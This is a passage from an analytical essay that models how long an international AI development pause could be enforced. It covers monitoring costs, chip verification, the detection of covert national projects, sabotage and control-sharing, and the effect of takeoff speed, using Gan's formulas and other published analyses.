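| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Window after two years (months) | Last month in which the members would fund deterrence |
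|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | 1.7 | Never |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 1.2 | Never |

A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it nears the frozen frontier, and growing computing power speeds up all of its work. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the basic example. Two followers with the same visible lag can therefore pose very different threats, and an agreement based only on the capability of each country's best model would not account for the difference.

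The more computing power a follower has, the further behind it would have to start for the members to fund deterrence. Without diffusion, the lag would have to be at least 11.6 months for a follower with as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months for one with half as much, and 4.9 months for one with a quarter as much.

Plan A's policy of spreading AI widely is a problem here because it removes the lag that gives a leader time to respond. When countries have equal capability, one can overtake another immediately, so the time the others have to respond must be measured by how long it takes to build a decisive lead.

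The follower is also more tempted to cheat when it expects a smaller share of control in a race. In the basic example, support ends at month 10.8 if the leader would hold 55% of control, and at month 2.9 if the leader would hold 60%. If the leader would hold 45%, giving the follower the larger share, support lasts until month 25.7.

All these dates are calculated by assuming that the follower has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader, or enough time that the limit doesn't matter. But the leader's computing power also grows. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, and its growing computing power shortened the time needed for that progress, support in the basic example would end at month 12.4. The leader's breakout would then be harder to deter than the follower's.

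### Keeping the window open

Cheaper monitoring and a quicker restart could both keep the agreement going longer. For a three-year pause, the table shows the last month in which Gan's members would fund deterrence.

| Price of monitoring | Immediate restart | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original price | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Original price | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
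| Twice the original price | Never | Never | Never |

At the original price, each month of delay in restarting AI development ends support for the monopoly about four months sooner. Besides switching on computers, a government would have to judge the evidence, decide to act and bring researchers back from other work. Keeping a team ready to restart could save time, but such a team would also make it easier for the leader to cheat.

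Halving the price of monitoring extends support to month 31.8, when only 4.2 months of the pause remain. The scheduled restart would then come before a new covert project could overtake the leader. Cheaper monitoring could also allow some agreements that would otherwise be impossible. At half price, the critical window is 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months a follower with the leader's computing power would need at the start.

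Matched safety research would also extend the agreement. Gan calculates that this verified programme raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6, based on a simulation in which it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year compliant pause by 32%. This makes a breakout less tempting and leaves members more to spend on monitoring. The critical window drops to 5.44 months, so support lasts until month 25.5. Verifying the programme would add costs, but the agreement would still last longer than before unless the price of monitoring rose by more than 27%.

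If a defector kept what it had learned, and this cut the risk of its breakout by 32% as well, the critical window would be 7.7 months by Gan's formulas, longer than without the programme. Support would end at about month 15. The members would want to match safety work that protects only compliant countries, such as joint checks on declared data centres, before sharing methods that a covert project could copy.

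Slowing the follower would also lengthen the window. In the full model, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9. Restrictions on chips could slow the follower's research, and better protection of the leader's secrets could slow diffusion. But a follower may not sign a treaty that keeps it behind, and secrecy about methods conflicts with the openness that Plan A relies on.

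In the model, the simplest way to stop the window from shrinking would be to stop computing power from growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends continued growth under a coordinated deal, as long as the parties prepare in advance to limit computing power if the deal breaks down. Forethought also accepts that more computing power could help make AI safer. The case for growth is strongest if nearly all the new chips go into monitored data centres that a covert project cannot use. The total could then grow without shortening the window much, whereas in Gan's model the follower's secret programme benefits from all of its country's growth.

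The essay *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes building response time into the limit on AI capability, by setting the limit at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous AI. If someone leaked a more efficient way to train models, the authority in charge would lower the permitted capability or reduce the number of chips anyone could hold. The two limits could partly replace each other, so permitting a stronger model but half as many chips might leave the same breakout time.

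The essay sets a long target to allow for error, since nobody can predict AI progress precisely and it aims to be confident that slow institutions would have at least one year to react. It also measures the time until dangerous capability is reached, which is a more useful endpoint than a frozen frontier if merely overtaking a rival isn't decisive.

The essay puts AI that can improve itself without human help only one to two years away at the current rate of progress. Two to three years of breakout time would therefore require tighter control of chips, destroying some existing models, or both. Destroying a company's copy would not remove models the public can already download, and a government might secretly keep a copy. The authority would also have to persuade members that a change in an uncertain forecast justified giving up models they were already using.

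### What a larger prize changes

A larger prize makes a breakout more tempting, but it also makes a compliant country's share of control more valuable, which can lead the members to spend more on preventing a breakout. The figures below use Gan's formulas and monitoring price, but he does not report the figures for the two larger prizes.

| Value of control (Z) | Temptation (ξ) | Most findings per month the members will fund | Critical window (months) | Support ends at about month |
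|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.056 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.078 | 8.9 | 11 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.122 | 7.4 | 17 |

When Z doubles from 4 to 8, the temptation to defect rises faster than the monitoring budget, and the agreement lasts about eight months less. When Z doubles again to 16, the budget catches up and the agreement regains most of that time. At Z = 32, the critical window would be only 4.9 months. On these assumptions, the agreement is most fragile when the prize is medium-sized and lasts longer when it is very large.

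That depends on whether more money can speed up detection. Extra inspectors, satellite images and rewards for informants might help for a while, but some covert projects could be hard to find however much is spent. If inspectors could never exceed 0.056 findings a month, the most that members would fund at Z = 4, deterrence would require a window of 12.5 months at Z = 8 and 16.4 months at Z = 16. Both are longer than the 12 months available when the agreement begins, so it could not deter a breakout even then.

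The perceived danger also affects the budget. When Gan assumes the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which at first deters the leader from answering a breakout, the members would fund deterrence only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25% chance, support ends at month 0.1.

As decisive capability gets closer, a secret sprint becomes more likely to succeed, which also raises the monitoring requirement. Suppose that at the start of the pause an undetected sprint has an 80% chance of success, and that a failed sprint leads to a race. At Z = 4, a 12-month window then requires only 0.013 findings a month. If after two years an undetected sprint is certain to succeed and the window has shrunk to 5.74 months, the requirement is 0.067, five times as high. The shorter window roughly doubles the requirement, and the sprint's better chance of success accounts for the rest of the increase.

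## Finding a secret project and responding to it

Detection depends in practice on what inspectors can see, although Gan's monitoring rates assume that governments can buy any amount of it. It also deters nobody unless a government will act on what inspectors report. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms. The assessment treated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. An AI agreement could fail even with excellent information if its members argued over what the information meant.

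### What inspectors can count

Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count. *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check compliance. To find chips already in use, the governments would look first at the largest data centres, which cover as much ground as a small city and use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They would find most of the rest through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10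 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

A count of chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. The tamper-resistant processors that Aarne and Petrie propose would supply the missing information, provided that every government trusts the factories that make them. They suggest that each major bloc keep its own observers in those factories at all times, and that inspectors take a random sample of the finished devices apart. If inspectors examine a fraction p of all devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that at least one of the n ends up in the sample is

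1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale cheating, and training a frontier model requires a large number of devices.

Inspectors would use several checks. Three independent checks that each had a 30% chance of finding a violation would together have a 66% chance. But if all three started from the same false inventory, the second and third might add almost nothing. Intelligence agencies are valuable partly because they don't start from the inventory. Aarne and Petrie expect these agencies to search for violations on their own and report to the international body, much as agencies do now with nuclear weapons technology. They can look for unexplained electricity demand, notice specialists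 who drop out of public view, and recruit people who know about a project.

Inspectors also need to know about models that a laboratory has built but not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to advance at a safe fraction g of full speed. If one firm secretly goes at full speed and the others notice only after a delay L, it gains a lead of L(1 − g). The others can then match its speed but cannot catch up, so the lead is permanent. If the agreed speed is half of full speed, a year's delay gives the cheating firm a six-month lead.

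The more dangerous a race is, the longer a delay the firms can tolerate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If the yearly risk of disaster in a race is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain the safe pace with any delay, however short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 15% a year, β is 10%, g is one half and the firms discount future profit at 10% a year. The minimum risk is then 2.5% a year. By the paper's payoff formula, the firms could tolerate a delay of about 16 months if the risk were 3%, and more than four years if it were 4%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* favours making the capabilities of unreleased models public, which shortens the delay or removes it.

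Much of this equipment is not ready. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many essential systems do not exist yet, according to Plan A's own assessment of verification. Work in areas including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

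Counting chips will also become less useful over time. *Introducing Plan A* warns that if a dangerous system could one day be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful states would work, because anyone might have a few such machines. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would always exist, but think this is tolerable because the most powerful models, which are the most likely source of danger, would need far more.

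### How large a hidden project could be

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, AI advances mainly through additional chips, which inspectors can count. The rules hold back better algorithms, which a covert project could copy. The group measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The covert project in the story has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total.

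That is one branch of the story, and the group's general estimate is wider. The group gives an 80% chance that a competent Chinese effort could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents) out of the count when the deal begins, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. One reader of the analysis put the median at 1.5 million, which does not account for later detection. *Introducing Plan A* uses a round 1.5% for the share that inspectors would fail to trace, and reports that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

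The group expects such slow progress because research depends on computing power, and a covert project would have little of it. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project would have 0.5% of the computing power that declared research uses. If research output grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the project would do about 7% as much research as all the declared laboratories together, and would need 14 months to do one month of their work. If output grew in proportion to computing power, it would need almost 17 years.

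But a project that can learn from others needs to do less research itself. If it had 1% of the follower's chips and still learned from the leader as quickly as the follower did before, Gan's simple catch-up formula implies that it would draw level with a frontier that had stopped advancing in about 28 months. Part of the difference between 28 months and a decade arises because drawing level is easier than gaining a decisive advantage. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much knowledge helps a team with few chips. Gan's formula assumes that the team can use everything it learns, which is too generous if new methods need large experiments before they work. The AI Futures Project's estimate would be too reassuring if a few published ideas could replace most of the missing hardware.

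A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked about an extreme case where a covert project develops a new, brain-like design and scales it up to superintelligence. The reply was that such leaps, which need far less computing power than the frontier uses, have been rare, and that they would become a greater worry than they are today only if Plan A increased the effort going into the search for them. This is a reasonable argument about the odds in any one year, but a rare discovery is more likely to happen at some point during a deal that lasts ten or twenty years.

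The starting date also matters, because a hidden project that began later would have less left to do. One of the group's researchers wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had taken over most of the programming in AI research. The scenario starts a year before that point, and he would prefer an even earlier start.

Estimates of the chance of detection are even rougher. The group is very confident that by 2040 it could rule out a covert project with lie detectors and monitoring that protects secrets. It thinks a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very probably be detected even without those tools, but is less sure. Its members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, but gave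 no calculation.

These odds mean little without a period of time. Suppose that inspectors and spies together find a project at an average rate of 1% a month:

| Time the project needs | Chance of finding it first |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% |
| 12 months | 11% |
| 28 months | 24% |
| 10 years | 70% |

The commenter's 70% is therefore a very bold claim if a covert project takes one year, though quite a modest one if it takes ten. Most of the confidence in detection comes from expecting the project to be slow. Anything that shortened the project, such as a leaked method or a late start to the agreement, would make the same inspectors much less effective.

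### What inspections give away

A government could improve its chance of detecting a secret project by demanding to see more, but it would have to show more in return. Gan notes that Coe and Vaynman blamed this tradeoff in 2020 for the rarity of arms control. An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating but not so much that it helps an attacker, and for some weapons there may be no such level.

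AI inspections can expose sensitive information in several ways. An inspector who checks that a training run is legal may learn how the laboratory trains its models. One who visits a military data centre may learn what the armed forces use AI for. Even a register of chip locations can be dangerous, because although it reassures both sides in peacetime, a rival could use it to target the chips in a crisis.

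Gan's formulas show how much of this harm an agreement could withstand. At the start of the pause, his agreement holds up to a monitoring price of 47, and he assumes a price of 27. If the harm from exposed secrets also grows with the amount of monitoring, it could add at most 20 to the price, about three quarters of the assumed price, before the two countries would do better to refuse the deal and race. The harm may also differ between the two countries. A state whose programme depends on a few well-kept secrets, or whose data centres are easy to strike, would reach its limit first.

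Dave Friedman lists things the parties to Plan A would still have to take on trust, even though the deal is described as trustless. These include each other's first declarations of computing power, the rules for classifying research, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The parties would also have to trust each other not to use the inspections for spying.

Better hardware could reduce what an inspector needs to see. A processor on the chip could confirm that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing anything else. Neither side would accept a processor that the other had designed alone, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one from each bloc, and having the device lock itself whenever their outputs differ. Each bloc then needs to trust only its own processor. This might raise the cost of the security equipment from, say, 5% of the chip's price to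 10%. The two blocs would still have to agree on a tamper-proof casing around both processors, or put one bloc's casing inside the other's.

On-chip devices protect secrets only at sites a government has declared. To rule out an undeclared site, inspectors must be able to visit places where no chips are supposed to be, including military bases, and no on-chip device can make those visits less intrusive.

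### Whether the others would restart

If inspectors find a covert project in time and both governments believe the report, the simplest response is for the betrayed state to resume its own development. Gan works out when it would do so. At his original payoffs, restarting recovers half of a control prize worth 4, and the state has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Extra spending subtracts 0.6, and the added danger of a second project subtracts another 0.2. The gain exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the state restarts.

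The threat to restart is credible only by a thin margin. If a lone breakout still carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the threat stops being credible once the risk in a race passes 53%. That limit rises with the value of control, to 72% when control is worth 8 and 84% when it is worth 16. A government that cared a great deal about control would therefore restart even if it thought a race would probably destroy it.

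At the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat is not credible for the first 6.1 months of Gan's pause, and better inspection would not help during that time. The members could close this gap by doing some of the safety research before they rely on the threat, or by preparing a response that does not require building dangerous AI.

### Sanctions, sabotage and chips within reach

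Sanctions are one possible response, but they are weak on their own. At Gan's original payoffs, a successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance, so sanctions that left the project running would have to reduce the cheating state's payoff by more than that. If the value of control rises to 16, the reduction would have to exceed 4.9. The sanctions would also have to last, but a state that had won a decisive advantage could force the others to lift them.

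Sanctions do more good when added to a restart. If they took a further 1.0 from a cheat that the others caught in time, the required detection probability would fall from 32% to 22%. The most useful sanction would probably be to cut off chips, since the agreement already controls who may buy them. The covert project then couldn't add chips or replace those that wore out. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would seriously handicap a project that needed ten years.

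A government could also sabotage the secret project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. According to the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the great powers already deter one another this way, because any of them could disable a rival's threatening project. Successful sabotage would spare everyone the dangers of a race, so a frightened government might be more willing to try it than to restart its own AI development.

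For the same reason, however, sabotage punishes the cheat less than a race would. Suppose sabotage always works and simply restores the pause. At Gan's original payoffs, the cheat loses the 0.6 it spent on the project and ends with 1.9, whereas a race would have left it with 1.0. Deterring the cheat then requires a 54% chance of timely detection instead of 32%.

The table gives the requirement for larger prizes and shows how confident a government must be that its rival is cheating before a response is worth the risk. The figures are calculated from Gan's payoffs, on the assumption that a breakout succeeds if the government does nothing and that a response to a false alarm destroys the agreement and starts a race.

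| Value of control (Z) | Required detection if the response is a race | Required detection if sabotage restores the pause | Confidence needed to restart | Confidence needed to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 54% | 79% | 44% |
| 8 | 50% | 78% | 57% | 36% |
| 16 | 60% | 89% | 45% | 31% |

As the prize grows, sabotage that only restores the pause becomes a very poor deterrent, because a member caught cheating loses only its investment and can try again. The other members would have to add a penalty, such as a smaller computing allowance for the offender. That penalty would need to be worth about 0.9 at the lowest prize and 2.7 at the highest.

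The confidence figures fall because a government stands to lose more by waiting. With control worth 16, it would have reason to sabotage a project that it thought probably didn't exist. This is dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often would be. A gap in the chip count might be an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and the officials deciding how to respond would be under great pressure. They could also make the opposite mistake. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warning away.

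Sabotage also has limits. The attacker must know where the project is, whereas a country can openly restart its own AI work knowing only that the project exists. A cyberattack may merely delay the work, and destroying a data centre does not destroy a model that its owners have copied elsewhere. The table also leaves out war. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could bring retaliation far worse than losing an AI race, and a cheating government might count on its rival's fear of that. The commenter who gave spies a 70% chance of success expected neither government to cheat, because both would know that a discovered project would very probably be bombed. That may be right about a small country, but between the United States and China, the credibility of a threat to bomb needs at least as much justification as that of a threat to race.

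Plan A includes a more deliberate version of the same threat, called "mutually assured chip destruction". The parties put their newest data centres on territory the other side can reach, so a state that openly broke the deal would lose the hardware it hoped to use. The threat works well against a state that seizes declared chips or expels the inspectors. It is also more believable than a threat to strike the enemy's homeland, because both sides accepted the possibility when they chose the sites.

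Destroying the declared chips built since the deal began does little against a hidden stock, and may even make that stock more significant. If the declared total had grown a hundredfold since the deal began, 500,000 hidden chips would equal only 0.0025% of it. Once both sides had destroyed everything declared since then, the hidden chips would again make up 0.25% of the world's supply.

The discussion of Plan A keeps returning to how many chips the world should have. A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry argued that plentiful chips and robots help a successful cheat. A covert project that produced a superior AI could use it to plan the capture of some of the huge data centres and robot factories nearby, while in a world with few chips and robots it would have to build its own, which others would notice. A member of the group answered that 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage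 when everyone else has vast numbers, but might give a large one if everyone else had none. By 2040, with negotiations stalled, such a project might be only a few years from automating AI research. Both points seem sound. When chips are plentiful, a covert project gains on the others more slowly, but its success is more dangerous.

### A sprint at the end

Good monitoring may also change when states cheat. Tan argues that verifying AI research slows a race while the technology is under development but destabilizes the final stage, when a state may try to break out. This is plausibly because inspections keep members close together in the race and let each see how near the others are to the goal. Near the end, each member knows that a rival could finish in one short sprint, which inspectors may report too late.

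Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They expect quick detection to keep any lead so small that the defector's chance of winning stays below the 74% that would make defecting tempting.

The two views are compatible if the value of a lead changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an even race gives each side a 50% chance of winning, and that early in the agreement each month of secret work adds 4 percentage points. Inspectors then have six months before defection becomes attractive. If each month adds 12 points near the end, they have two. Inspectors who found every project within four months would therefore keep the agreement stable early on but leave it open to a sprint near the end.

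Tan proposes sharing the AI's value between the states, so that each gains less by deploying first. As the second state's share approaches one half, the value the AI must have before a state wants to deploy first rises without limit. In the earlier example with a loss from catastrophe of 10, this threshold rises from 1.7 when the second state gets nothing to 3.3 when it gets a quarter.

Tan shows that a certain share removes the "suicide region", the range in which states deploy an AI that is not worth its risks. With these numbers, his payoffs give a share of 44%. Each state would then wait until the AI was worth 15, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two states jointly. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the division must be to equal, and with a loss of 100 the share is 49%.

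Gan's formulas give a similar result for a secret breakout. Even without inspectors, the temptation to cheat would disappear if a successful cheat had to hand over enough of the control it won. The share required would be 22% when control is worth 4, 38% when it is worth 16, and about 44% for very large values.

A promise to share control is hard to rely on because the state that has to honour it would have just broken another agreement and defeated its rivals. Suppose the members promise one another half of the control, whoever gets there first. When control is worth 4, the promise is enough to deter a potential cheat if it sees at least a 44% chance that it would have to share. When control is worth 16, that chance must be at least 77%. If control is valuable enough to make sharing necessary, the winner also has more reason to refuse and more power to do so.

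Tan also proposes making states liable for a penalty if they deploy an unsafe AI. For liability alone to remove the suicide region, the penalty would have to be at least twice each state's loss in a catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could collect it after an existential disaster, but thinks the prospect of owing it would still deter states. It is easier to make a company expect a penalty from a court than to make a great power expect one under a treaty.

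Members could make a winner more likely to share by building the division of access into the chips before anyone wins. They could use the processors Aarne and Petrie describe to make verifiable commitments about a chip's future behaviour, as well as to check its past behaviour. Aarne and Petrie discuss using such guarantees to protect a balance of power or a state's sovereignty. The joint authority might, for example, let its chips run the most advanced models only while every member had access to them. A winner would then have to replace or defeat the hardware before it could keep everything for itself, which would give the others more time to respond. The guarantee would not bind chips outside the system, which are the ones a covert project would use.

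## Whether a faster takeoff makes the agreement more fragile

A faster takeoff leaves the members of an agreement less time to respond to a breakout. It turns a head start of a few months into a larger gap in capability, and it brings forward the point after which nobody can punish a defector. But it may also shorten the period in which members are tempted to defect. If the chance that somebody defects is 10% each year, it is 15% over 18 months and 65% over ten years.

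Takeoff speed also means different things under the two forms of agreement. In a joint project, it is the speed of the members' own progress, which they can choose to slow. Under a mutual limit, no takeoff happens while everyone complies, so takeoff speed refers only to how fast a defector could progress, or how fast everyone would progress in a race.

### How long a takeoff might last

In its work on pacing American AI, the AI Futures Project uses an example in which it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It stresses that it is highly uncertain about the speed. Gan reports that the group's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

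*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability than the group's earlier forecasts did. A better algorithm improves an AI system only after somebody has trained a model with it, and the earlier forecasts left out the training time. One forecaster also sets a six-month minimum length for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, in case research contains unknown steps that must happen one after another. He limits the slow takeoffs too, because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design and production, which he thinks would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

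In Gan's model, AI speeds up AI research as it improves, so an 18-month takeoff takes about 15 months to make the first half of its progress and 3 months to make the second. The table shows the gap between a leader and a rival six months behind on the same path, as a share of the takeoff's total progress. The figures come from Gan's formula for full-speed progress, but he does not report them.

| Point in the leader's takeoff | Gap in an 18-month takeoff | Gap in a 36-month takeoff |
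|---|---|---|
| Six months after it begins | 10% | 2% |
| Six months before it ends | 20% | 18% |
| When it ends | 71% | 60% |

A six-month lead is worth about seven times as much at the end of an 18-month takeoff as near the beginning. Doubling the takeoff's length changes this little, because most of the extra time is added to the early part. The second half of the progress takes about four months instead of three.

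Inspectors who needed three months to find a covert project would find it 4% of the way through if it began at the start of an 18-month takeoff, but only as it finished if it began at the halfway point. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff, but the final stage of any accelerating takeoff will be short.

### Fewer years of temptation

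The comparison between 15% and 65% assumes the yearly chance of defection is the same in both cases. For 18 months to be as risky as ten years at 10%, the yearly chance would have to be about 50%. The prospect of winning a large prize soon might raise it that far, but it would have to increase fivefold.

Successful breakouts matter more than attempts, and a slow takeoff gives the other parties longer to stop each attempt. Suppose inspectors take ten months on average to find a covert project, and must find it within 24 months in a slow takeoff or 4 months in a fast one. They would catch 91% of projects in time in the slow takeoff and 33% in the fast one. If the agreement survived every attempt they caught in time, the chance of a successful breakout would be about 9% over ten slow years and about 10% over 18 fast months. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them could make either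 takeoff look safer, but they show that a slow takeoff is not automatically safer.

A faster takeoff shortens the period of temptation only if the agreement ends when the takeoff does. That could be true of a joint project that carries AI to superintelligence. But a mutual limit on AI development has to last as long as its members need to make AI safe, and a faster takeoff would not reduce that time. Members who expected a very fast takeoff might even want a longer pause. They would then have less time to respond to a defection, while the temptation to defect would last at least as many years.

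Gan's simulations make it possible to estimate how long a pause should last when someone might cheat. In them, a race from the outset carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and longer pauses with safety research lower that risk as long as everyone complies. The last two columns of the table, which are not Gan's, add a 10% chance each year that someone defects and starts a race as dangerous as one from the outset.

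| Length of pause (months) | Catastrophe if everyone complies | Chance of a defection | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27% | 10% | 32% |
| 24 | 7% | 19% | 21% |
| 36 | 2% | 27% | 23% |
| 48 | 1.5% | 34% | 28% |

On these assumptions, a pause of about two years is best, because after that the growing chance of defection outweighs the benefit of more safety research. The calculation overstates the risk of long pauses, since a race that began after three years of safety research would be less dangerous than one that began at once. But it also understates risk, because Gan's figures assume that the first country to finish its takeoff can prevent a catastrophe in the other. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

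With a 36-month takeoff, a pause of the same length removes less of the danger. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe is 26% after two years of full compliance and 10% after three, compared with 87% in a race. Including the same chance of defection raises the risk to 38% for a two-year pause and 31% for a three-year one. A slower takeoff therefore requires a longer pause, which gives members more time to cheat.

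### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

States sometimes fight even though both would be better off with a settlement. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that one cause is a commitment problem. A declining state might accept a settlement if its rival promised to keep treating it well. But the rival will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that several apparently different causes of war involve this same commitment problem, and that large, rapid shifts in power create it.

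A simple example with invented numbers shows why the speed matters. Two states share benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years. If they fight now, each expects half of the total of 200, minus a cost of 20, which leaves 80. If they stay at peace, one of them grows stronger, and after n years it will leave the other only a fifth of whatever remains. Until then, the most it can offer is the whole 10 each year. The declining state can therefore get at most

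10n + (200 − 10n) ÷ 5 = 40 + 8n

The best possible offer reaches 80 only if the shift takes at least five years. If the shift takes one year, the offer is worth 48, so the declining state fights, even though peace would have saved the two states a combined 40. The rising state would promise more later, but the declining state has no reason to believe that promise.

A takeoff of 18 months would leave little time for such payments. But each state might lose far more than 20 by racing to superintelligence. If each lost 60, racing would be worth only 40, and the declining state would accept even an immediate shift in power. A fast takeoff is therefore most harmful to a bargain between governments that think a race would be fairly safe.

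In an AI pause, the shift in power may be hard to see, because growing computing power makes a breakout easier without changing the visible gap. Gan contrasts his model with Powell's on this point.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine how a state could bind itself before gaining a decisive advantage, because international pressure would no longer work on it afterward. He raises the possibility that the United States could build the commitment into its AI systems, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to create a new AI without the same safeguard. He thinks the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself that much. But he also points out that a state able to dominate its rival might decide that doing so was not worthwhile, particularly if some of the rival's nuclear weapons might survive.

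*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about rivals that are uncertain. If rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, a credible promise of restraint would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs. If they had serious doubts, which the paper considers more realistic, weaker reassurances might be enough to avert a preventive war. A faster takeoff would make reassurance harder in both cases, because safeguards and a record of restraint take time to build, and a sudden jump in capability could remove a rival's doubts.

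The risk of preventive action may be highest when takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow. Delaney argues that a very fast takeoff could catch China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. If takeoff lasts months or years, China has a reason to act and time to do so. He estimates a chance of about 25% that threats or acts of sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, based on multiplying three rough judgements: a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down.

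A takeoff slow enough to leave time for sabotage also leaves time to enforce an agreement by punishing a breakout. Intermediate takeoff speeds are therefore dangerous without an agreement but fairly favourable to one.

### Two results on takeoff length

The effect of takeoff length varies widely in Gan's model. In his main example, where a follower six months behind might break out, the members are willing to fund enough monitoring to deter it until month 18.9 of the pause. Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves that date only to month 19.1.

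Speed could still matter. Gan adjusts the slower version so that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start, and the catch-up time then shrinks at almost the same rate as before. He also starts the pause at the very beginning of the takeoff, so the follower only has to repeat the leader's pre-takeoff progress to draw level. How quickly AI would improve beyond that point therefore barely affects the calculation. The result applies to a breakout that succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the leader, but it is weak evidence about one that must go much further to be decisive.

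The second result concerns two countries with equal capability and computing power. A defector is ahead from its first day, so the others' response window depends on how long the defector needs to build a decisive lead. Gan calls this lead Δ (delta) and measures it as the progress a full-speed programme makes in the first Δ months of a takeoff.

The window follows from comparing two amounts of research. Let research capacity grow at a rate γ (gamma) per month, starting from 1. A programme that runs at full speed for the first Δ months does an amount of research equal to

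(e^(γΔ) − 1) ÷ γ

A secret programme that starts in month d of the pause begins with the larger capacity e^(γd). In τ months it does

e^(γd) × (e^(γτ) − 1) ÷ γ

The breakout becomes decisive when the second amount equals the first, which gives the response window:

τ = ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)] ÷ γ

The formula has no term for AI's help with research, because both programmes pass through the same levels of capability and get the same help at each.

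In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the formula simplifies to

τ = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

At the start of the pause, the bracket is 2 and the window is 12 months. After a year, the bracket is 1.5 and the window is 7.0 months. After two years, the bracket is 1.25 and the window is 3.9 months. The members stop funding deterrence at month 12.4, when the window falls below its critical length of 6.9 months.

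| Lead that is decisive (months of full-speed progress) | Window at the start | Window after one year | Window after two years | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Never |
| 9 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

If a breakout is decisive only once the defector has completed the whole takeoff, the first column is the length of the takeoff. An agreement between equals could then never start with a six-month takeoff, but it could last nearly two years with an 18-month one. With a 36-month takeoff, the formula gives an end in month 46, if the members planned a pause that long. Doubling the length of the takeoff thus roughly doubles the life of the agreement, whereas in the first result it added only a few days.

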